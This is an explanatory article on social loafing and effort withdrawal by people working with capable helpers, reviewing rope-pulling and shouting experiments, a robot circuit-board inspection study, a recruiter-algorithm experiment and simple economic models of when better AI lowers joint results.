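# When partners of highly capable AI helpers stop trying, and whether help should depend on effort

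## What effort withdrawal is, and when it does harm

Effort withdrawal occurs when someone puts less effort into a task because a capable helper is there to make up the difference. The helper can be a colleague, a robot or an AI system. The partner is the one who receives the help and chooses how hard to work. Partners are usually people, but they can also be software that learns to act in a team. A student with a chatbot may ask for the answer before attempting the exercise. A driver whose car keeps itself in its lane may look at the road less often. Researchers have measured this effect in groups of people since the nineteenth century, and economists, rehabilitation engineers and computer scientists have since found it in their own fields.

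A helper that notices its partner easing off can go on helping as before, do less, or make its help conditional on the effort it sees. Which response makes sense depends on why the partner eased off and whether anyone is worse off as a result.

### Ropes and shouting

The first measurements came from Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who had people pull on a rope or a two-wheeled cart, alone and in groups. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) dates the experiments to the second half of the nineteenth century. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the rope figures preserved in a later German summary. A person pulling alone managed 63 kg on average, three people together 160 kg, and eight people 248 kg. If all eight had pulled as hard as they did alone, they would have reached 504 kg, so the group pulled about half of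 what it could have.

Schimmel and Daniel explain in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* that Ringelmann attributed the shortfall to poor coordination. People who pull at different moments waste force even when each is pulling as hard as they can. Alan Ingham and colleagues first separated this from a real drop in effort in 1974. They blindfolded people and let them believe that others were pulling on the same rope, when nobody was. Poor coordination was now impossible, but people still pulled at only 90% of their solo force when they believed they had one companion, and at 85% when they believed they had several.

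Latane and colleagues studied noise instead of rope pulling, since noise is easier to measure. They asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could, and each student produced on average 40% of the sound pressure he produced alone. In a second experiment, students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they couldn't hear one another. On some trials, a student shouted alone but was led to believe that others were shouting with him. Students who believed they were shouting with one other person reached 82% of their solo intensity, and those who believed they were shouting with five others reached 74%. In real groups of six, students reached 36%. Of the 64 percentage points lost in those groups, about 26 came from people trying less and the other 38 from voices and sound waves interfering with each other. Latane and colleagues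 called the loss of effort social loafing, which means that people put less effort into a task when they do it in a team than when they do it alone.

They offered several explanations, and the most useful one is arithmetical. If n people share the credit equally and nobody can tell who did what, each person gets only 1/n of the credit that their extra effort earns, but makes all of that effort. An experiment that Shepperd describes fits this well. Kipling Williams and colleagues gave each student a microphone and explained that it would show how loudly that student had shouted. The students then shouted equally loudly whether they thought they were alone or in a group.

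### What lowers effort and what raises it

In 1993 Karau and Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing and found that people put in less effort when working collectively than when working alone, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations on average. Their explanation, the collective effort model, is that people work hard on a shared task when they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to change the group's result, and the result to bring them something they value. They put in less effort when any one of these expectations is missing.

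*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of people inspecting circuit boards after a robot had checked them, cites Karau and Williams's finding that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their share of the work, when they see little value in the task, when a co-worker performs well, and when group members' contributions duplicate each other. The last two conditions describe working with a good helper fairly well.

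Watching people more closely may not stop them from withdrawing effort. *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses* (Kerr and Bruun, 1983) reports experiments in which every member's output was identifiable at every group size, yet motivation still declined as groups grew. In larger groups, each member's effort seemed more dispensable, meaning that the group seemed more likely to do just as well without it. Monitoring can restore the link between performance and credit, but it doesn't motivate a partner who has correctly worked out that extra effort will not change the result.

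The same reasoning can also lead people to try harder. Williams and Karau reported in 1991 that people who expected a co-worker to perform poorly worked harder together than alone, provided the task mattered to them. Psychologists call this social compensation. Comparison with a moderately stronger teammate can also motivate people, according to TU Dortmund's (2021) announcement of a large review by three of its psychologists.

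*Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021) combined research on effort losses and gains, covering 622 effect sizes from about 320,000 people, and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. This makes loafing look much less like a fixed human tendency, and the 1993 average is probably due in large part to the kind of team that loafing researchers chose to set up. Dispensability mattered in the newer data too, as people tended to ease off when the team could do without their contribution and work harder when the team needed it. According to TU Dortmund, the losses also appear to be larger in laboratories than in the field. *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains* (Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of field and vignette studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. A designer therefore has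 no grounds for assuming that a partner will slack as soon as help arrives, and whether the help makes the partner's effort dispensable matters more.

### Help that replaces effort and help that rewards it

Economists call help a substitute if it lowers the return to the partner's own effort, and a complement if it raises that return. A tutor who supplies answers is a substitute for study, while one who explains a method is a complement because the student gets more from the next hour of practice.

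A small model shows what a substitute does. Suppose a task succeeds if either party succeeds. The helper succeeds with probability h. The partner chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the partner's own chance of succeeding, and the two chances are independent. Effort costs the partner e²/2, so each further bit costs more than the one before. Success is worth V = 0.8 to the partner, whoever achieves it. The team fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is

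1 − (1 − h)(1 − e) = h + (1 − h)e

and the partner's net payoff is

V[h + (1 − h)e] − e²/2.

A little more effort brings a benefit of V(1 − h) per unit, because it matters only when the helper fails, and a burden of e per unit. The partner does best when the benefit equals the burden, at e = V(1 − h), so the partner puts in less effort as the helper gets better.

| Helper's ability (h) | Partner's best effort (e) | Team's chance of success | Partner's net payoff |
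|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

In the row for h = 0.5, adding a helper that succeeds half the time lowers the team's success rate from 80% to 70%. If the partner had kept working at 0.8, the team would have succeeded 90% of the time. Yet the partner has made no mistake, because the partner loses 0.08 from the drop in success but saves 0.24 in effort, a net gain of 0.16. With these numbers, the team does better than the partner did alone only if the helper succeeds more than 75% of the time, but the partner gains from any improvement in the helper.

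If only the partner cares about the result, the middling helper leaves the partner better off and harms nobody. If customers or patients also depend on the result, they bear the ten-point drop but don't benefit from the effort the partner saves. Their loss is larger than the partner's gain once their combined stake in success is more than 1.6, twice the partner's own. An employer with a stake that large may prefer a weaker helper. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar result in a richer model, where an employer who wants effort from a human worker is more likely to leave the decision to that worker and invests less in making the AI reliable.

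If the task succeeds only when both parties succeed, the result reverses, and a better helper leads the partner to work harder. The chance of success becomes h × e, and the partner's best effort becomes Vh, which is 0.4 when h = 0.5 and 0.72 when h = 0.9.

Kerr and Bruun tested something close to this contrast with 189 students of high or low ability. On some tasks the best member's score counted for the whole group, and on others the worst member's did. They predicted that ability would have opposite effects on effort in the two cases, since weaker members have little reason to try when the best score counts and stronger members have little reason to when the worst one does. The results matched the prediction. Larson, Bihary and Egan, in *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, found a complementary gain in effort even without any apparent difference in ability. People put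 more into a tiring physical task when it was a critical part of a two-person job than when they did it alone.

The model simplifies by assuming that the partner knows exactly how good the helper is and gets nothing from the work itself. But Shepperd cites experiments in which people who found a task interesting worked as hard when their results were pooled as when they worked alone. The model also assumes that the helper helps just as much whatever the partner does, which is the one assumption a helper is free to change.

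### Four behaviours that look alike

A helper usually sees only movement or output, and quite different things can lie behind a drop in either.

One is sensible delegation. The partner in the row for h = 0.9 has nearly stopped working, and the team succeeds more often than before. Such a partner knows what it has handed over, has no reason to hide it, and would take the work back if the helper got worse.

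Inattention is harder to see, because the partner means to do the job and carries out the steps. In *Lean back or lean in?*, people checking after the robot searched almost all of each board and rated their own effort as high, but still missed more defects than people working alone. Their ratings did not reveal the inattention. Across the studies that Torka and colleagues pooled, people who had worked harder in a team reported doing so, but people who had eased off did not.

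Deliberate free riding means leaving work to others while sharing the result. It differs from delegation because the other side has not agreed to do the work. Shepperd describes an experiment by Norbert Kerr in which people pumped air towards a set target. Those with a capable, hardworking partner pumped less than those working alone. So did those whose capable partner was visibly slacking, apparently because they refused to be taken advantage of, which psychologists call the sucker effect. Imitation did not explain this, since people who worked for their own score next to someone equally idle kept pumping at full effort. A human helper who suspects free riding may therefore withdraw effort too, leaving nobody working. Software agents that learn under one shared team score can also end up contributing nothing, though not intentionally.

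Inability can also look like effort withdrawal. A partner who is ill, exhausted or new to the task may be trying as hard as they can and producing little. In the model, a partner who has no helper and finds every unit of effort twice as burdensome has a best choice of effort of 0.4, the same as the able partner chooses beside a helper with h = 0.5. Someone who observed only the 0.4 could not tell the two partners apart, but cutting the help would bring more work out of one than the other.

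### When doing less does harm

Someone who uses a calculator for the arithmetic on a tax form puts in less effort than before, and this harms no one. Withdrawing effort does harm in four situations.

The most obvious harm is that the helper's errors go uncaught. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment by Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers found that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. In the model, the partner of a helper with h = 0.9 rescues 8% of the helper's failures, compared with 80% at full effort, so an organisation that pays for two checks in this arrangement gets little more than one.

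Withdrawal also does harm when the partner needs the practice. The model includes only success on the current task, but a pupil does an exercise to be able to do the next one, and a patient relearning to move an arm is in much the same position. An error-free helper removes the problem of uncaught errors but makes the loss of practice worse, because it leaves the partner no reason to try.

The payoffs in the table leave out the helper's time, which may be scarce. This is roughly right for software that can serve many people at once, but wrong for a nurse or a teacher. If a nurse spends an hour doing what one patient could have managed alone, another patient goes without that hour, and the first patient's payoff doesn't include the loss.

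Finally, the helper may stop working, as when a network fails, a subscription lapses, or a car's lane-keeping shuts off on a badly marked road. A partner used to a helper with h = 0.9 works at an effort of only 0.08, so if the helper drops out unnoticed, the chance of success falls from 91% to 8%. In the model, the partner can return to 0.8 as soon as it notices. In practice, a driver needs a few seconds to recover, and a worker whose skill has faded through disuse may need months.

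## People inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin ran the circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* to test whether people put less effort into checking a robot's work, as they can when working with a reliable human colleague.

### A robot arm and a blurred picture

The analysis covers 42 students, 22 who worked alone and 20 who worked after the robot. Each inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, shown four at a time, for cracked capacitors, surface scratches and soldering faults. In the robot condition, red marks showed where Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly found a defect. The students had to look for anything Panda had missed and remove any marks they thought were wrong.

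Each image started out blurred, and students used the mouse to move a white-framed square that sharpened only the part inside it. The square was a fifth as wide as the image, so searching a whole board took many movements. The software used these movements to record how much of each board a student had uncovered and how long the search took. The researchers preferred this method to an eye tracker so that the students would feel less observed.

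Panda's inspection was staged. The arm held a webcam over real boards and appeared to photograph them, but the researchers had already chosen which defects to mark. They divided the images into four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last, so the students who followed it had only five unmarked defects to find in the whole session. The students working alone saw no marks, but they watched the same demonstration and believed that Panda was inspecting a different set of boards, so both groups worked with a robot running nearby. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback on their performance.

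### The same search, with fewer defects found

Average coverage stayed between 87.5% and 92% of the board in both groups. Students in both groups sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last. The groups did not differ significantly in area covered (p = .395) or time (p = .708), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if working after the robot had no effect. Afterwards, both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search and said they had felt responsible for the task.

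The difference appeared in the five defects that Panda left unmarked. Students working alone found 4.23 of them on average and missed 15%, while students working after Panda found 3.30 and missed 34%. Panda and a student together still found about 98% of all 96 defects, assuming the student left the correct marks in place, compared with about 80% for a student alone. But Panda would have found nearly 95% on its own, and the student's job was to catch the rest.

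The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of people's scores, and reported U = 148.5, Z = −1.83 and p = .029. A Z of −1.83 gives a p of roughly .07 on a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The published effect size implies a Z closer to −1.89, which would give the reported .029 on a one-sided test, so the printed Z is probably a slip and the test was probably one-sided. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided version would have missed the usual threshold of .05. A t-test that allows for the groups' unequal spread, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives a two-sided p of about .03. The result is suggestive at best, because it depends so much on the choice of test and comes from only 42 people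 and five defects.

The researchers had predicted that students working after Panda would uncover less of each board and spend less time on it, increasingly so as the session went on, and would miss defects as a result. The students did miss defects, but the study detected no fall in the area they uncovered or the time they spent. The sample was large enough to detect only a large difference between the groups, so a modest fall in effort could have gone unnoticed. The formal comparisons of area and time also left out the fourth block, the only one in which Panda missed anything, although average search times there were about the same in both groups.

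### Why the students might have missed more

Cymek and her co-authors suggest that the students kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite a 2012 study by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which people using an automated assistant called up the information they needed to spot its error, missed the error anyway, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter and colleagues, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. The explanation fits the board results, but the experiment did not measure attention. The mouse record shows only which part of a board was sharp, and a student's eyes or thoughts may have been elsewhere. The researchers propose recording brain activity in future studies.

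The students may also have had good reason to trust the robot. By the fourth block, Panda had marked all 72 defects. Someone who began with no opinion about its reliability could reasonably put the chance of a miss at about 1 in 74 per defect, or roughly one missed defect in every three blocks. Few people would closely search the 80 boards in each block to find so few defects.

Trust can build up much faster than this. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists could adopt the suggestion, however,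 while the students had to go on searching. The students didn't finish sooner, as they could have if they had decided that searching was pointless. Trust may therefore explain why their attention dropped, and the drop may have consisted of looking without processing.

A third possibility requires no loss of motivation. Students working alone came across 24 defects per block, so they regularly practiced finding them, while students working after Panda saw 240 images in a row with no unmarked defects. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes a well-established effect in which people miss far more targets when targets are rare. The effect has persisted despite many attempts to reduce it. Because a nearly perfect helper rarely misses anything, its partner may overlook the few misses while trying as hard as ever. The board experiment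 can't distinguish this from loafing without another group that worked alone on boards with equally few defects.

The marks may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested this with 163 people who searched alone for a letter T among Ls. On some trials, a red circle surrounded one of the letters. For one group, the circles were fairly reliable, surrounding the T on 75% of the trials that contained one. When a circle surrounded the wrong letter, this group found the T only 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who never saw circles. Another group, whose circles were right only 25% of the time, found it 62% of the time, so the harm came from marks that people had learned to rely on. On trials with a circle but no T, the group with reliable circles also gave up sooner, after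 3.3 seconds instead of 4.4.

If Panda's marks had worked in the same way, the students should have finished their boards sooner as well. They may instead have taken the same time overall but spent part of it inspecting the marked spots, leaving less for everything else. This shift would not show up in the average time per board.

None of these explanations requires the students to have seen the robot as a colleague. *AI Warning* (Landymore, 2023) reported the result as a sign that people have begun to see robots as teammates, but the researchers did not measure whether the students felt part of a team. The students sat behind a partition and never dealt with Panda directly. Marks from ordinary software might have had the same effect.

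### Gift bags and chemical checks

In the board experiment, self-rated effort held steady and performance fell. An earlier experiment found almost the opposite pattern. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls of specified colours. Each person worked once for an individual result and once towards a shared result with either a human or a robot. The numbers of bags filled and errors made did not differ between conditions, but people reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot.

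The tasks may explain some of this. Every bag a person fills adds to the total, whatever the robot does, but rechecking a correctly marked board adds nothing. The participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human, so they had little reason to leave the work to it.

Measured checking did fall in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 work on chemical products, where people followed a nearly faultless human checker. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains that checking was one of three tasks participants did at once. In a version where second checkers couldn't see the first checker's ratings, they did not cut back, so knowing that someone else had done the same job wasn't enough to make them ease off. The first checker's ratings covered a whole product, so effort can fall even without marks that draw attention to particular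 spots. The participants did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone.

The chemical task also made it easier to see when people reduced their effort, because participants could choose not to check a product and the software would record it. The students inspecting boards had no other task, and skipping a board would have been conspicuous. When people can't easily skip a step, they may reduce their mental effort instead.

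Cymek's follow-up was more like the board experiment. In its second part, 57 people searched for the letter E in noisy images designed to resemble mammograms, again by moving a sharpening window with the mouse. Some worked alone, some believed they were the first of two checkers, and some came second and saw marks they believed a human colleague had made. These marks were correct for three blocks and then disappeared, leaving nine unmarked targets in the last block. On average, second checkers found 3.05 of the nine and people working alone found 3.21, a difference well within chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much of the images they searched or how long they took.

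This weakens the idea that following a very good checker is enough to dull attention, but there are two reasons for caution. The targets were so hard to find that even people working alone missed nearly two thirds of them, which left little room for a further decline. The marks also vanished completely, so the second checkers probably noticed that their colleague had started to miss things, which would explain why their coverage held steady or rose slightly in the last block. Panda, by contrast, went on marking 19 of 24 defects, so the students had no warning that it had become less reliable. If that is why the results differ, occasional misses by a helper are more dangerous than a complete breakdown.

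### Studies since 2024

No one appears to have repeated the board experiment with a robot and a larger sample, and newer related work is mixed. *Idle Minds*, a paper from the 2025 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, reported experiments in which the effect of an AI teammate on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) gave seven groups of four people a chatbot for a brainstorming task. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and brainstorming differs from board inspection because people can always add another idea.

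People do not always rely on a robot when they can. In *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gorny and Schäfer (2025) set up a realistic production line where a worker decided whether to pass components on to a coworker, either another participant or an industrial robot. They found strong evidence of aversion to the robot. Their setup is closer to a factory than the computer screens the students used, but it does not measure loafing. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek considers the laboratory setting the main limitation of the board study and wants tests with skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

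The 2026 study *When robots reshape teams* recorded brain activity, as the Berlin researchers had recommended, during team search-and-rescue exercises. Replacing a human teammate with a robot did not reduce mental workload, whether measured by self-reports or neural activity, and teams found as many victims as before. The recordings did show changes in how team members' brain activity synchronised, which questionnaires often miss. None of these studies tested people who had to catch the rare errors of a nearly perfect checker, so they neither confirm nor refute the circuit board result.

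### What the helper could have noticed

If Panda had used the mouse record to adjust its help to the students' effort, it would have had no reason to change anything, because they covered about nine tenths of each board at the same pace as people working alone. Asking the students would not have helped, because they rated their effort as high. A sense of responsibility is not a reliable sign of attention either. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people whose team had committed a moral failure held themselves more responsible when their teammate was an AI than when it was human, with average ratings of 47.8 and 40.8. The students who worked after Panda also felt responsible, but they still missed a third of the defects it had left for them.

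A helper can learn more from errors it has planted, because it knows what an attentive partner should find. Airport scanners already insert fake threats into images of luggage for a related reason, which is that real threats are rare. But a handful of planted errors is weak evidence about any one person. If attentive students find each defect 85% of the time, as those working alone did, about one in six of them will find three or fewer out of five by chance. A helper that reduced its assistance at that point would often penalise people who were paying attention.

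Expecting individual feedback may sustain effort better than being observed. In an experiment reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who monitored an automated system in pairs made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance did not show this loss.

The helper can also change when it shows its results. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched each mammogram themselves before seeing the computer's marks. The helper doesn't need to judge anyone's effort to do this, but the delay loses some of the benefit of correct marks. When the marks were correct, people who saw them only after their own search missed 11% of the cancers, while those who saw them from the start missed 6%.

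## Recruiters given better and worse algorithms

The students who inspected circuit boards all worked after the same nearly faultless robot, so that experiment could not show whether a less reliable robot would have kept them more alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua tested a similar question by giving professional recruiters algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with a weaker algorithm were slightly better at judging job applicants than those with a stronger one, and he concluded that an organisation may sometimes do better by not giving its staff the best AI available.

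### Judging applicants on mathematical ability

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which applicants were good enough. The recruiters did not see the scores. They clicked buttons to reveal parts of each CV, and the software recorded their clicks and how long they took.

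He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of about 45. One group had no algorithm. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which from their instructions. The 85% algorithm was the best that some 400 software engineers had produced in an earlier experiment, and the 75% one combined two middling entries. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned help, learning after each whether they had been right. The main analysis covers the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

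Recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision. Dell'Acqua used these ratings for a second measure of accuracy, which runs from 1 for a wrong answer given with extreme confidence to 10 for a right answer given with the same confidence. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for the group with no algorithm.

| | No algorithm | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect algorithm |
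|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters given the weaker algorithm made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those given the stronger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .52). Their advantage on the ten-point score was borderline significant (p = .06 or .05, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controls for). Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures.

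The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no algorithm, while those with the weaker algorithm spent ten seconds longer. Clicks did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so the recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent longer on the information without uncovering more of it. This is not quite the pattern the title suggests, because the weaker algorithm seems to have increased effort, and there is little sign that the stronger one reduced it below what recruiters did unaided.

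The accuracy gain came mainly from the 72% of recruiters who described themselves as experienced. With the weaker algorithm, their share of correct decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of experienced recruiters without an algorithm. The gain among less experienced recruiters was only 0.4 points, but that estimate is so imprecise that the two groups may not differ. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters learned to work better with the weaker algorithm. That may have happened during the practice rounds, but their advantage over recruiters with no algorithm was 0.30 points on the ten-point score in both halves of the main task.

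### A model of when to investigate

Dell'Acqua explains this with a small model in which the recruiter can either act on the algorithm's advice or investigate the applicant at a cost C. A correct decision is worth 1. Investigating always reveals the truth, so it is worth 1 − C. If the recruiter thinks the applicant is good with probability P, acting at once is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore investigates only when P lies between C and 1 − C, which means the advice has left enough doubt to justify the cost.

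The algorithm gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to score high, with density as^(a−1), and the others tend to score low, with density a(1 − s)^(a−1). The number a is the algorithm's precision. At a = 1 every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant and the score is useless, and as a grows the score comes close to certainty. If half of all applicants are good, the probability that an applicant with score s is good is

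P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)].

Take C = 0.2 and a = 2. The formula then reduces to P = s, and all scores from 0 to 1 are equally common. The recruiter investigates the 60% of applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.8, and is right about all of them. For the other 40% the recruiter follows the score and is right 90% of the time on average. Overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Investigating cost 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which leaves the recruiter with 0.84. The same calculation for other levels of precision gives:

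| Precision (a) | Algorithm alone | Applicants investigated | Accuracy | Accuracy net of effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

Accuracy starts at 100%, because a useless algorithm leads the recruiter to investigate everyone. It falls to a low of about 95.6%, when the algorithm alone would be right about 80% of the time, and then rises again. The recruiter's net payoff rises throughout, so a conflict arises only if someone else has a stake in the decision, as in the earlier model of a task that succeeds if either party does. Moving from a = 1 to a = 2 lowers accuracy by four points and raises the recruiter's net payoff by 0.04, so it does net harm if a correct decision is worth more to everyone else combined than to the recruiter.

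In the model, a weaker algorithm can lead to higher accuracy than a stronger one, but this is unlikely for the pair Dell'Acqua tested. When the cost of investigating, C, is 0.2, algorithms that are right 75% and 85% of the time both lead to an accuracy of about 96%. With the weaker one, accuracy is about half a point higher if C is 0.1 and about two points lower if C is 0.3. The model also implies that recruiters with no algorithm should work hardest, since nothing resolves their doubt, but in the experiment they spent ten seconds less per application than recruiters with the weaker algorithm.

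### When effort does not bring certainty

The model differs most from the experiment in assuming that effort always reveals the truth, since recruiters working alone were right only 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple. He notes that if effort didn't always reveal the truth, the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped, and the best algorithms would lead to better decisions than no algorithm.

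This matters a good deal for the choice between his two algorithms. Suppose investigating is only as reliable as these recruiters' own judgement, giving the right answer 72.3% of the time whatever the algorithm recommended, and still carries an effort penalty of 0.2. The recruiter should then investigate only when the algorithm's best guess is less than 52.3% likely to be right. As the algorithm improves, accuracy still falls at first, to about 61% with one barely better than a coin toss. But the 75% algorithm now leads to 76% accuracy and the 85% algorithm to 85%, a nine-point advantage for the stronger one.

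Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underrate the algorithm always make better decisions, but the proof again assumes that their investigations are never wrong. His experiment contains a counterexample. Recruiters with the perfect algorithm, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a mistake.

Recruiters with the 85% algorithm followed only about 74 of every 100 recommendations. Since 74.4% of their decisions were correct, they must have rejected roughly 18 correct recommendations and only 8 wrong ones. The figure for the weaker algorithm, which recruiters followed 53% of the time, is harder to believe. Someone who ignored that algorithm would have agreed with it about 61% of the time by chance, if their errors were independent of its errors. To reach 75.4% accuracy with so little agreement, the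 recruiters would have had to catch nearly all of its mistakes. They may have been unusually good at spotting them, or the measure of following may not be a simple count of agreement.

### Whether the recruiter should have been involved

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins raised the main objection to the study by comparing each pair with its algorithm working alone. He points out that recruiters added nothing to the 75% algorithm and lowered the 85% one to 74%. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, where studies usually find that a good algorithm improves a person's decisions but the person makes the algorithm's worse. On this view, the recruiters with the stronger algorithm intervened too much.

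This is right for the task as Dell'Acqua set it. The recruiters had to predict a test score from a few facts on a CV, and their knowledge of people and workplaces was unlikely to help much. If they had accepted every recommendation from the stronger algorithm, withdrawing effort would have been sensible delegation. But Collins's comparison can't be made on the ten-point score, because the paper doesn't give the algorithms' own scores on it.

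Real hiring differs from the experiment in ways that could justify keeping a person involved. Dell'Acqua mentions applicants who write their CVs to score well with screening software, and information that recruiters have but the software lacks. These differences suggest that a recruiter's effort would add something in real hiring, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. If a firm or regulator insists on a human decision anyway, comparing recruiter-algorithm pairs with each other is the relevant test.

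People can sometimes outperform a helper that is better than they are. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which no worker alone was more accurate than an AI that was right 85% of the time, and every worker gained from its recommendations. Some workers exceeded 85% with the AI's help, which the study counted as a successful collaboration, but there were about a quarter fewer successes when others could see how much the workers relied on the AI. A helper that visibly tracks its partner's reliance could therefore discourage the partner from using good advice.

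Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in time. Besides being given different percentages, recruiters read that the stronger algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that these words mattered more than the numbers. If so, a firm could keep the better algorithm and describe its mistakes more bluntly.

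Ethan Mollick also overstates the study's result in his popular book *Co-Intelligence*. In a passage Collins quotes, he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In the paper's tables, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain.

### Supplying a weaker helper on purpose

Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations might choose lower-quality AI to keep people engaged or, preferably, build "custom AI" designed to hold their attention. In his results, recruiters given the 75% algorithm scored one point higher on correct decisions than those given the 85% one, a difference that may not be real, and they took about 60% more time per application. A firm that followed the stronger algorithm without exception would have gained ten points and saved all of that time.

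Using a weaker helper to counter effort withdrawal also gives worse help to everyone, including partners who were paying attention and partners who can't do the work themselves. The less experienced recruiters were correct 2.5 points more often with the stronger algorithm than with none, but only 0.4 points more often with the weaker one. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but the results are in the direction we would expect if people with little judgement of their own depend most on the quality of the advice.

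The proposal is strongest where a partner's full effort would almost always produce the right answer, demand little of the partner and be valuable to someone else. Carefully checking a drug dose against a chart might meet these conditions, but guessing a stranger's mathematics score doesn't.

### Newer models of better AI and worse results

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) have since worked out more general conditions under which a better helper lowers the joint result. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, they show that output can fall if the AI is unreliable or if the person's skill depends on practice. If the AI is fully reliable and skill is fixed, a better AI reduces effort but never output, because the person keeps adding to the AI's contribution until more work is no longer worth the effort.

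A special case from their paper shows how a more reliable AI can lower output. Suppose a finished task is worth 1. The person can always complete it alone, but the effort takes 0.2 off its value to them, and they have to decide how much to do before finding out whether the AI's work is good. If the AI gets the whole task right 75% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.75 and doing the work is worth 0.80, so the person does the work and the task always gets done. At 85% reliability, relying on the AI is worth 0.85, so the person stops working and expected output drops from 1 to 0.85.

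This fall is much steeper than the one in Dell'Acqua's model, where the recruiter sees a score for each applicant and can investigate the doubtful ones. A helper that shows which of its answers are uncertain therefore lets its partner save effort without giving up on every case at once, and the helper doesn't have to get worse.

Unreliability does not always have this effect. Aouad and colleagues find that making an unreliable AI more capable when it works lowers output, up to a point, if the returns to further input shrink at an accelerating rate, but always raises output if they shrink at a slowing rate. They also find that people at any given skill level produce at least as much with a better AI, but practise less, so over time more of them end up at lower skill levels. This can reduce average output when skill fades quickly and depends heavily on effort.

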